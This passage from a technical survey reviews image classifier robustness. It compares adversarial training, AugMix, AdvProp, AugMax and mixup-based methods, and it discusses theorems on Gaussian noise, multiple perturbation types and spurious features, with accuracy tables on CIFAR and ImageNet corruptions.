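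Overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions can also be hard to spot. AugMix leaves out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and an operation that blanks out part of the image, to keep its training images separate from ImageNet-C. But it keeps posterizing, which reduces the number of distinct colour levels, and Rusak and colleagues show that posterized photographs look much like heavily compressed JPEGs, which ImageNet-C includes.

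The theory behind AdversarialAugment assumes that the training corruptions include every corruption that may occur later and never change the correct label. Under these assumptions, Calian and colleagues prove that the error on those later corruptions falls to zero as the training data grows, for a two-class problem that some network of the chosen design can solve perfectly. The result holds for idealized versions of both DeepAugment and AdversarialAugment, so it gives no reason to prefer the worst case to the average when data is plentiful.

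They then checked how well the image-to-image networks could imitate the benchmark's corruptions. For 640 pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they adjusted each network's weights until its output matched the corrupted image as closely as possible. The average similarity was 0.91 for the enlarging network and 0.84 for the compressing one, and only brightness and snow were hard to copy. This search mildly penalized large weight changes instead of enforcing the training limit ν, so the networks could produce more here than the adversary could reach in training.

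When random and adversarial training use the same alterations, overlap with the test corruptions helps both, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Overlap matters more for the ImageNet result in the last row of the table. Nearly four fifths of that drop in average error comes from the digital corruptions, which include pixelation and JPEG compression, and the adversary was editing networks built to compress or enlarge images. However, DeepAugment randomly damages two of the same networks and, even with AugMix, has an error of 59.1% on digital corruptions, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. Adding the adversarial search lowers the error to 44.3%. The adversary therefore seems to find useful distortions that random damage misses, whether or not they resemble the test corruptions.

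### AdvProp

AdvProp, by Cihang Xie and colleagues, trains on ordinary adversarial examples alongside clean images but processes the two differently. Most convolutional networks use batch normalization, which rescales each signal a inside the network with its mean and standard deviation over the current batch:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a-\mu_{batch}}{\sigma_{batch}}$$

Adversarial images produce different means and standard deviations from clean ones, so statistics from a mixed batch fit neither group well. AdvProp keeps separate statistics for clean and adversarial images, shares nearly all other weights, and uses the clean-image statistics at test time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (*AugMax*, 2021) say it improves both clean accuracy and robustness to changes in the data.

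On CIFAR-10-C, most of AdvProp's benefit seems to come from the adversarial examples themselves, not from giving them separate batch-norm statistics. After tuning the perturbation budget, Kireev and colleagues got 82.9% accuracy with AdvProp and 82.7% with plain ℓ∞ adversarial training, and plain ℓ2 adversarial training did better than both. When Wang and colleagues gave randomly augmented AugMix images their own statistics, accuracy changed from 89.0% to 89.1%, well within the variation between random seeds. Both tests used small images, so separate statistics could still matter more for large ImageNet networks.

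AdvProp takes more computation than standard adversarial training with the same attack, because the network also trains on the clean copy of every image.

### AugMax

AugMix, the random baseline for AugMax, works in three stages. It sends an image through three parallel chains, each applying one to three random operations such as a rotation or a posterization. It blends the three results with random weights w, then blends that mixture with the original image in a random proportion m. AugMax keeps the operations random and lets an adversary choose only the blending:

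$$\max_{m,\,w}\; L(\theta,\,g(x;m,w),\,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le m\le 1,\;\; w_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here g is the whole chain of operations and blends. The adversary controls four numbers, one for m and three for w, compared with 3,072 for a PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 image. It starts from random values and takes up to five or ten gradient steps, stopping as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image. The result can't be more extreme than a blend of images that AugMix might have produced.

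The classifier then trains on the clean image x and the adversarial blend x* together, with a penalty for inconsistent predictions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[L(\theta,x^*,y)+L(\theta,x,y)\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\left(f(x),\,f(\tilde{x}),\,f(x^*)\right)$$

In this formula, f gives the network's class probabilities, x̃ is an ordinary AugMix version of the image, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three predictions agree. Raising the penalty's weight λ from 1 to 10 increased CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 88.9% to 90.7%.

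Wang and colleagues found that AugMax did only slightly better than AugMix until they also changed the network's normalization. Their new layer sends half of the signals through AdvProp-style separate batch statistics and half through instance normalization, which rescales each image by its own mean and standard deviation. Since this layer could also help random augmentation, they tested both AugMax and AugMix with it. The table gives corruption accuracy in %, averaged over three runs of a small Wide ResNet.

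| Normalization | CIFAR-10-C, AugMix | CIFAR-10-C, AugMax | CIFAR-100-C, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C, AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 89.0 | – | 64.6 | – |
| Separate batch statistics | 89.1 | 89.6 | 64.1 | 65.1 |
| Separate batch statistics and instance | 89.7 | 90.7 | 65.0 | 66.4 |

The full method gains 1.7 points over plain AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, of which about 0.9 come from the adversary and the rest from the new normalization. On CIFAR-100-C, the equivalent test with 100 classes, the adversary adds 1.3 points. The paper's largest gain over AugMix on corrupted images, 3.5 points on CIFAR-100-C with a ResNeXt-29 network, comes from a comparison that changes both the adversary and the normalization.

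On ImageNet-C, AugMax's gain over AugMix almost disappears. A ResNet-18 scored 34.6% with AugMix and 35.0% with AugMax and the new normalization. The AugMax model was also 0.4 points less accurate on clean images. Adding DeepAugment to both methods raised the scores to 45.8% and 46.6%. This second source of random variety therefore added more than 11 points, while worst-case augmentation and the new normalization together added less than one.

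AugMax trains quickly for an adversarial method. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, an epoch took 2,669 seconds with ordinary training, 3,622 with AugMix, 5,264 with AugMax and 37,162 with PGD adversarial training. Compared with AugMix, AugMax took about 45% longer and PGD took about ten times as long.

### How much the adversary should control

Wang and colleagues also trained networks against stronger adversaries. One of them, AdvMix, draws five random settings for the operations (rotation angles, for example), keeps the most harmful and blends at random. Another, AdvMax, chooses harmful settings and harmful blends, and adds an attack that warps the image. These are the results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 (accuracy in %):

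| Training | What the adversary chooses | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| AugMix | Nothing | 78.2 | 62.7 |
| AugMax, new normalization | Blending | 78.5 | 64.0 |
| AdvMix | Settings of the operations | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| AdvMax | Settings, blending and a warp | 56.6 | 38.7 |
| PGD adversarial training | Every pixel, within a norm ball | 60.9 | 47.7 |
| AugMix and PGD together | Every pixel, within a norm ball | 61.7 | 51.4 |

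Letting the adversary choose the settings lowers accuracy on corrupted images by almost six points compared with AugMix, and the strongest adversary leaves the network less accurate on them than ordinary training does. Clean accuracy also falls, which suggests that the training images have become too hard to learn from. For example, if one random setting in ten makes an object unrecognizable, AugMix wastes a tenth of its images, but an adversary choosing among five random settings has at least one such setting available 41% of the time and will usually pick it.

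Hard augmentations also cannot replace varied ones. In Rusak and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C without the noise corruptions, AugMix, which uses no adversary, scored 50.4%, against 47.7% for adversarial noise training. AugMix also scored higher in Wang and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet-C, at 37.6% against 35.3%.

The risk of making corruptions too severe may also explain why, in Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' 2026 traffic-sign tests, gradient search significantly outperformed random draws only after training on mild rain. An adversary restricted to mild rain is less likely to hide the sign completely.

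## Must robustness to one kind of change cost robustness to another?

Improving robustness to one kind of change does not, in general, require losing robustness to another. Resistance to attacks and accuracy in Gaussian noise are closely linked in theory, so they should tend to improve together. Researchers have proved that resistance to two different attacks can conflict, and that adversarial training can make a model depend more on misleading features, but both proofs apply only to particular kinds of artificial data. None of these results implies that adversarial training must reduce accuracy on images with fog or low contrast.

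### Errors in noise and nearby errors

The best theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help comes from a theorem about Gaussian noise that Ford and colleagues applied to image classifiers. They start from the linear case described earlier. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, it must have an error only 0.23 away from the clean image, although the noise has a typical length of about 5.5. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the flat boundary can push the image across it, and that part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, so an attacker can leave it out.

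The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell, extends this to classifiers of any shape. Let E be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ, which must be below one half, be the chance that a noisy copy of an image lands in E. If D is the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E, then

$$D \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

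The right-hand side is the distance the earlier formula gives for a linear classifier, and the two sides are equal when E is everything beyond a flat boundary.

The proof resembles the problem of enclosing a field with the shortest fence, where the best shape is a circle. Here the problem is to find the error set whose probability grows most slowly when the set expands by a distance r in every direction. For a set with a flat boundary, the expansion raises the probability from Φ(a) to Φ(a + r/σ). Borell showed that no other set with the same starting probability grows more slowly. When the expanded set has probability one half, r is the median distance to the original set, and rearranging gives the bound.

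At the perturbation sizes that researchers defend against, the bound requires a very low error rate in noise. When σ is 0.1, the median noisy copy can be 0.5 away from the nearest error only if the classifier misreads at most about three noisy copies in ten million. Real networks make far more errors than that. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1 and found that about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1% in the same noise. For those images, D can be at most 0.31.

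They also compared five networks with the bound. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies and used 200 steps of PGD to search for the error nearest to each copy. The measured distances were close to the maximum the bound allows, although PGD can overstate the distance by missing closer errors. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had larger distances mainly because it made fewer errors in noise.

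Researchers can quickly test a new adversarial defence by measuring its accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues did this for several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. These defences had only made errors harder for gradient-based attacks to find. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the test would have revealed the problem early.

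The theorem is a limited guide to adversarial training because it concerns attacks on noisy copies of an image, whereas adversarial training protects the area around the clean image. The distances to the nearest error from the clean image and from a typical noisy copy agree for a flat boundary but can differ for other shapes. A classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 1 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond it. It would resist every ℓ2 attack up to that size but misread practically every noisy copy at a distance of 5.5. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits is a milder real example, since it resists small ℓ∞ changes but does worse than an ordinary network in strong noise.

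Large distances from noisy copies to the nearest error require a low error rate in noise, but a low error rate does not guarantee them. Suppose the errors form thin parallel sheets, 0.02 apart, that take up 0.1% of the space. The error rate in noise is then about 0.1%, so the inequality permits a median distance of 0.31, but every input is within about 0.01 of an error. Training on noise could therefore make a network accurate in noise but leave it easy to attack.

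The proof also depends on noise that spreads equally in all directions, whereas fog moves an image far in a particular direction. At the strongest severity, the benchmark's fog moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 10.2, so an error on the foggy image shows only that some error lies within 10.2 of the clean one. A network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 or 1 can still have an error within that distance, whether or not it handles fog.

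### Two attacks that no classifier withstands

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, built a classification problem in which resistance to one attack rules out resistance to another. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₀, is a strong clue that equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d inputs are weak clues, each a normal variable with mean yη and variance 1. Because η = α/√d for a constant α, each weak clue is almost useless alone, but all of them together are very informative.

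An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η can change every weak input slightly but can hardly change the strong one. An ℓ1 adversary with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong input, but only by using its whole budget. By the theorem, a classifier's error rates under these two attacks average at least one half, so on average it does no better than giving every example the same label.

The proof takes an example from each class and shows that the two attacks can make them indistinguishable.

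1. Start with an example labelled +1. The ℓ∞ adversary lowers every weak input by 2η, so the weak inputs now average −η, as they would for the label −1. The strong input still points to +1.
2. Start with an example labelled −1. The ℓ1 adversary reverses the strong input, which now points to +1. The weak inputs still average −η.
3. Both procedures produce exactly the same distribution of inputs. If the classifier answers +1 on a share p of them, it is right with probability p in step 1 and 1 − p in step 2.

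The same argument holds with the labels swapped, so the accuracies under these two attacks add up to 1. An adversary that searches for the worst change does at least as much harm.

With d = 3,072, α = 2 and p₀ = 95%, η is about 0.036. The accuracies below (in %), calculated from the model, show what a classifier has to give up.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack of 2η | ℓ1 attack of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
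| Uses only the strong input | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Adds up the weak inputs | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.5 |
| Always gives the same label | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The conflict depends on the attack budgets, which are just large enough to reverse each kind of clue. If the ℓ∞ budget falls from 2η to η/2, the classifier that adds up the weak inputs is 84.1% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack and still 97.5% accurate under the ℓ1 attack.

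The conflict also depends on the adversary using the label to compute its attacks. In step 1, the adversary pushes all the weak inputs towards the wrong answer. If each weak input instead moves by 2η in a random direction, the changes nearly cancel and the classifier's accuracy stays at 97.7%. Damage to the strong input doesn't affect this classifier, so it withstands random versions of both changes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a conflict between, for example, robustness to Gaussian noise and robustness to impulse noise.

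Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts. They model a rotation as a rearrangement of the inputs that moves the strong clue to one of N positions among the weak ones. The error averaged over the two attacks is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. This setting is closer to natural corruptions, since cameras do tilt, but here too an adversary chooses the worst rotation for each image.

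They expected real images to show a weaker version of the conflict, and their experiments showed one. On CIFAR-10 they used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255, or about 7.8. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks alone kept 71.0% accuracy under them but only 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. A network trained on ℓ1 attacks alone kept 66.2% under those, so without any conflict one network could reach 66.2% against both. A network trained on the more harmful of the two attacks for each image scored 61.1% when the attacker could choose either. The conflict therefore reduced measured accuracy by about five points.

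### Training against several attacks at once

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that part of this cost came from the search for attacks and not from a true conflict. The earlier methods ran a separate PGD attack for each norm and then either kept the most harmful result or trained on all of them. Each search ignored the changes that the other norms allowed. Their method, multi steepest descent, combines the norms inside a single search:

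1. From the current altered image, take one attack step for each of the three norms.
2. Project each result back into its own ball.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

The perturbation set is the union of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in %. An attacked image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack of that type. Maini and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 test images.

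| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 75.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 | 82.7 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| Most harmful of three separate attacks | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 70.8 |
| All three separate attacks | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 | 76.8 |
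| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 74.2 |

Compared with training on ℓ∞ alone, multi steepest descent is only 2.7 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks, and it is 7 points more accurate under ℓ2 attacks and 37 points more accurate under ℓ1 attacks. Its accuracy was 48.0% against ℓ∞ attacks alone and 47.0% against all attacks together, so it also withstood the other attacks on nearly every image where it withstood the ℓ∞ attacks. At Tramèr and Boneh's smaller budgets, with a larger network, Maini and colleagues reached 63.2% against both attacks, up from the earlier 61.1% but below the 66.2% that would mean no conflict. They warn that this comparison used weaker attacks than their main tests.

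These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers one synthetic distribution and perturbation budgets chosen to erase each of its predictive features. Photographs have predictive features of many strengths, and some of them survive all three attacks. Training against all three still lowers accuracy, but much of the loss is on clean images, where the ℓ2-trained network is nine points more accurate than the one trained with multi steepest descent.

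Training on the union of attacks did not produce broad robustness to natural corruptions. Of the six adversarially trained networks, the one most resistant to all attacks came fourth on CIFAR-10-C, 8.5 points behind plain ℓ2 training. The six rank in the same order on CIFAR-10-C as on clean images, which fits the earlier finding that a large budget lowers corruption accuracy mostly by lowering clean accuracy. Maini and colleagues' ordinary network scored 66.0%, below the 74.6% that Kireev and colleagues got with a similar architecture, so the gains over ordinary training are probably overstated. The comparison among the six is more informative, though Maini and colleagues present it only as an exploratory test and did not tune any budget for corruptions.

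Testing against a single attack can also overstate robustness. The ℓ1 network resisted the ℓ1 version of PGD on 69.1% of images, but other attacks within the same ball cut that to 7.9%. Because training gave the network little ℓ1 robustness, its poor result on corruptions is little evidence of what successful ℓ1 training would do.

### Why adversarial training can spread weight onto spurious features

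A different kind of conflict arises when a useful pattern in the training data disappears later. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network can use the grass as evidence for "cow" and then fail to recognize a cow at the beach. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied how adversarial training affects reliance on such spurious features in linear regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class.

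The inputs X are normal variables with covariance matrix Σ. The target is a weighted sum of some of them plus noise with standard deviation σ_w. The inputs with non-zero true weights are the core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information once the core features are known. With θ for the model's weights and θ^opt for the true ones, the variance of the model's prediction error is

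$$\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{opt})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{opt}) + \sigma_w^2$$

An attacker with budget ε can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q. The norm q is the dual of the attack's norm, which measures the most that a change of size 1 can do. An attacker always pushes the prediction further from the target, so an error of size |r| becomes |r| + ε‖θ‖_q. Squaring this and averaging over normally distributed errors gives

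$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. When ε is zero, the loss is simply σ_θ², and the true weights minimize it. Any attack adds a price for large weights, and the way the price is counted depends on the norm:

- An ℓ1 attacker puts the whole budget on the input with the largest weight, so ‖θ‖_q is the largest absolute weight.
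- An ℓ2 attacker divides the budget in proportion to the weights, so ‖θ‖_q is the ordinary length of the weight vector.
- An ℓ∞ attacker moves every input by ε at once, so ‖θ‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights.

Splitting weight between two inputs lowers the largest weight and the length of the weight vector, but not the sum of the weights. This is why ℓ1 and ℓ2 training favour spurious features. The table shows an example with one core feature, whose true weight is 1, and one spurious feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Both features have variance 1, σ_w is 0.1 and ε is 0.5. The table compares the loss of a model that uses only the core feature with the loss of one that splits its weight equally between the two. The last column multiplies the spurious feature by 3 and divides its weight by 3.

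| Model | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ attack, spurious feature × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Weight shared equally | 0.060 | 0.220 | 0.323 | 0.505 | 0.301 |

The core-only model predicts better without an attack, but the shared model is better under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks because an attack of the same size changes its predictions less. In this example, ℓ∞ training favors the core-only model until the spurious feature is about 2.1 times its original size. A feature three times as large needs only a third of the weight, so a fixed change of ε moves the prediction less.

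Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model used only core features, the attacker would use its whole budget on them, and the model would benefit from using the untouched spurious features too. The reverse holds if the model used only spurious features. At equilibrium, the model uses a mixture of both, with more of the spurious features as ε grows. This reasoning fails for an ℓ∞ attacker, which can alter the spurious features without weakening its attack on the core ones.

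They checked this numerically with two core and three spurious features, measuring the share of the squared weights on the spurious ones. The share rose with ε for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, it rose only when they scaled the spurious features up. They then broke the correlation by adding random numbers to the coefficients that generate the spurious features. A model trained on all the features was always more vulnerable to this change than one trained on core features alone, although its loss before the change could be higher or lower.

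The harm can be large. In the two-feature example, if the spurious feature becomes independent of the core one, the shared model's ordinary loss rises from 0.06 to 0.51, while the core-only model's stays at 0.01.

As in the two-band model from the section on image frequencies, adversarial training penalizes large weights because an ℓ2 attacker can exploit them. The high-frequency input in that model was faint and needed a large weight, so adversarial training nearly stopped using it, whereas the spurious input here is as large as the core one, so adversarial training uses both. Whether adversarial training drops or adopts an unreliable feature therefore depends on how much weight the feature needs.

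The theorem may make adversarial training look worse than it is in practice because it assumes unlimited data. Under that assumption, ordinary regression finds the true weights and puts none on the spurious features, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them. Real networks already use backgrounds and textures after ordinary training. Moayeri and colleagues did find that adversarially trained image classifiers rely more on backgrounds, especially with ℓ2 budgets, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

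### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on a spurious feature

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a model in which the ordinary classifier already uses the spurious feature. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature is noisy and always centred on yμ₁. The spurious feature is centred on yμ₂ in a share ζ of the training examples and on −yμ₂ in the rest, so with ζ = 0.95 it agrees with the label in 95% of them. In the balanced test data, it agrees only half the time.

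Because the core feature is noisy, the spurious one adds useful evidence in training. The best linear classifier on clean data multiplies the spurious feature's natural weight by a factor c between 0 and 1, which solves

$$c = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta} - \frac{c\,m_1 m_2}{m_1+c^2m_2}\right)$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the separabilities of the two features. A feature's separability is the squared distance of each class from the midpoint, in units of the noise. When ζ is 0.5, c is 0 and the classifier doesn't use the spurious feature. As ζ approaches 1, c approaches 1 and the classifier uses both features in the same way.

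Full adversarial training computes new attacks after every update, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues use a two-stage substitute. They fit a classifier to clean data, move every training example one step towards the wrong answer with that fixed classifier, and then fit a second classifier to the moved examples. With noise of variance 1 in every input, the second classifier's weights are

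$$\text{core: } \mu_1-\varepsilon\delta_1, \qquad \text{spurious: } c\,\mu_2-\varepsilon\delta_2$$

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the attack's unit-size moves and c solves a longer version of the same equation. An ℓ∞ attack has δ₁ = δ₂ = 1, so it takes the same amount from both weights. An ℓ2 attack moves each input in proportion to its original weight, so it takes most from the feature that the classifier uses most.

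Three cases calculated from these equations show when the difference matters. Each feature is a single input. ε is 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.14 for ℓ2, following the paper's rule of multiplying the ℓ∞ value by the square root of the number of inputs. The weight ratio is the spurious weight divided by the core weight, and accuracy is the percentage correct on balanced test data.

| Training data | Weight ratio: ordinary / ℓ∞ / ℓ2 | Accuracy: ordinary / ℓ∞ / ℓ2 |
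|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.75, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1 | 0.28 / 0.25 / 0.31 | 82.3 / 82.7 / 82.0 |
| ζ = 0.95, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1.5 | 0.93 / 1.06 / 1.07 | 67.3 / 65.2 / 65.1 |
| ζ = 0.95, μ₁ = 1.5, μ₂ = 1 | 0.47 / 0.46 / 0.49 | 89.3 / 89.5 / 89.0 |

With moderate bias, the ordinary classifier gives the spurious feature a small weight. ℓ∞ training lowers the core weight by 10% and the spurious weight by 19%, so the classifier relies less on the spurious feature, while ℓ2 training makes it rely more on that feature. With severe bias, both kinds of training increase reliance on the spurious feature if it is easier to read than the core one. If the core feature is easier to read, ℓ∞ training helps slightly even with severe bias.

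Wang and colleagues found the same regions when they solved the equations over a range of values with a budget of 0.01. They also trained linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data, first with the two-stage method and then with attacks recomputed at every step. Both sets of results agreed with the theory. Small patches of improvement appeared for ℓ2 attacks, which they attributed to chance.

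The two improvements in the table are small, at 0.4 and 0.2 points, and the loss in the middle row is 2 points. The study has no experiments on photographs, mainly because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a real background is from a real object. So the result shows that ℓ∞ training need not increase reliance on spurious features, but not how often the training reduces that reliance.

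Wang and colleagues' conditions also differ from those of Moayeri and colleagues. Multiplying a feature and its noise by 3 makes the feature harder to corrupt with a fixed perturbation budget but leaves its separability unchanged. Wang and colleagues fix the noise variance at 1 when they plot their results, so a more separable feature is also a larger one. Size and separability might both matter for images, but their effects can't be distinguished from these plots.

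### Consequences for fog and contrast

The theorems cover three different kinds of change, and none of them is fog or low contrast:

| Work | Kind of change | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Random Gaussian noise, and attacks on noisy images | Any classifier |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Two attacks, each computed from the label | One strong clue and many weak ones |
| Moayeri and colleagues | Broken correlations | Linear regression on normal inputs |
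| Wang and colleagues | Broken correlations | Linear classification of normal clusters |

The models can nevertheless represent simple versions of contrast and haze. As in the two-band model, halving the contrast does not change the sign of a linear classifier's score, so the linear classifiers in the models of Tramèr and Boneh and of Wang and colleagues lose no accuracy from it, whatever the training method.

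In regression, adversarial training does slightly reduce robustness to lower contrast, because the size of the prediction matters. With only the core feature from the example above, adversarial training with ε = 0.5 shrinks its weight from 1 to about 0.93. Predictions at half contrast are already too small, and the lower weight shrinks them further, raising the squared error from 0.26 to 0.30. A classifier that needs a score above some fixed level could have a similar problem, which fits the earlier conjecture that adversarially trained networks ignore faint objects, but this is an analogy and not a consequence of the theorem.

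Haze can be modelled crudely as adding the same amount to every input. In Tramèr and Boneh's model, adding 2η leaves the classifier that uses the strong input at 95% accuracy but reduces the one that adds up weak inputs to about 51%, because it now labels nearly every example +1. ℓ∞ training favours the strong input, so in this model it should protect against haze. On CIFAR-10, however, an ℓ∞-trained network lost 17 points of accuracy on fog.

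The results on broken correlations apply even less directly. The benchmark's fog covers the whole photograph, but ships still appear on water and frogs on leaves, so the background is as good a clue to the label as before. Relying more on backgrounds would hurt only if fog hid the background more than the object, which neither group studied. Those results matter more for photographs taken in new places.

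In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, AutoAugment improved accuracy on both noise and fog, which is direct evidence that a model can become more robust to one without becoming less robust to the other.

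## Can one model gain both kinds of robustness?

Yes, but so far the models that gain both lose accuracy on clean images. Plain adversarial training already makes some CIFAR-10 networks resistant to attacks and more accurate than ordinary networks on corrupted images. Several methods aim to do the same without losing clean accuracy. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the best documented one kept its clean accuracy and improved on every corruption, but it classified only about 6% of images correctly under a strong attack.

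A fair test takes all three accuracies from one set of weights, because the budget that suits corruptions is much smaller than the one that suits attacks. The network should beat an ordinary one on corrupted images and hold up under a many-step attack, and its clean accuracy shows the price. Three networks from earlier sections come out as follows (accuracy in %, with the ordinary network's figure before the arrow):

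| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (Mądry and colleagues) | 96.3 → 87.3 | 77.3 → 81.0 | 45.8 (PGD, 8/255) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (Maini and colleagues) | 90.2 | 66.0 → 82.7 | 61.6 (ℓ2 attacks of 0.5) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 budget of 0.25 (Gavrikov and Keuper) | 75.8 → 74.1 | 40.9 → 42.0 | 18.9 → 61.2 (ℓ∞ attack of 0.5/255) |

All three networks gain both kinds of robustness. The first loses nine points of clean accuracy. The second starts from a weak baseline, which inflates its gain. The ImageNet network gains only one point on corruptions, and the attack it faced was one-sixteenth the size of the usual CIFAR-10 attack. A method designed for both goals has to improve on these results.

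### Mixing images before attacking them

The team that had called the two kinds of robustness independent later tried to combine them. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, joined two methods. Mixup, the older one, trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$x_{mix}=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad y_{mix}=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

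The second method attacks the blend. It picks a wrong class at random, takes one gradient step that makes the image look more like that class, and moves a small part of the label to it:

$$x_{adv}=x_{mix}-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_{mix},y_{target})\right),\qquad y_{adv}=(1-\varepsilon)\,y_{mix}+\varepsilon\,y_{target}$$

The budget ε varies at random between 0 and 0.025 (about 6.4/255), so the wrong class gets at most 2.5% of the label. The network trains on equal numbers of plain and attacked blends.

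Laugros and colleagues argue that an attack adds weak but real evidence for the wrong class, so a label that ignores this evidence is slightly inconsistent with the image. Training with their labels but without mixup gave 69.4% clean accuracy, versus 68.3% for the same attack with ordinary labels and 73.3% for ordinary training. The 1.1-point gain over ordinary labels is small for a comparison with one network per method and 10,000 test images.

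The table shows what share of its clean accuracy a ResNet-50 kept under each kind of change. Interpolated adversarial training, an earlier method, attacks the images first and then mixes them.

| Change | Ordinary | Targeted attacks only | Interpolated adversarial training | Mixup, then targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Frost | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
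| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| JPEG compression | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Rotation | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The combined method beat ordinary training on all 19 corruptions tested: the 15 standard ones plus rotation, translation, occlusion and a colour shift. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images, so the ratios are a fair comparison here. Each component offset the other's weaknesses. Training with the attacks alone badly hurt performance on fog and contrast, as in earlier experiments, while mixup alone hurt performance on motion blur, pixelation and JPEG compression.

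Mixup probably helps on fog and contrast because it makes objects faint. Reducing an image's contrast to a share c gives

$$c\,x+(1-c)\,\bar{x}$$

where x̄ is the image's average brightness. This is the mixup formula with a blank grey picture as the second image, and fog is similar, with a cloud as the second image. With the settings that Laugros and colleagues used, the stronger photograph has less than 70% of its normal contrast in nearly a quarter of the blends. If adversarially trained networks fail in fog because they learn to ignore faint patterns, mixup is a natural remedy, since it rewards them for naming the faint object too.

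The method does much less well against attacks, with a score of 0.08 under PGD, or about 6% accuracy. That attack, at about 10/255, was larger than any used in training, so the network may hold up better against smaller ones, but the paper doesn't test PGD at a smaller budget. Laugros and colleagues attribute the low score to the one-step attack used in training and expect a many-step one to do better, though they had not tried it. The network kept its full clean accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, more likely because 40 steps were too few than because the network is robust. This attack normally searches for the smallest change that works and should eventually succeed against any network.

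Adding mixup to the targeted attacks improved robustness to corruptions but lowered the score under the least-likely-class attack from 0.74 to 0.45.

### Attacks that combine light, colour and rotation

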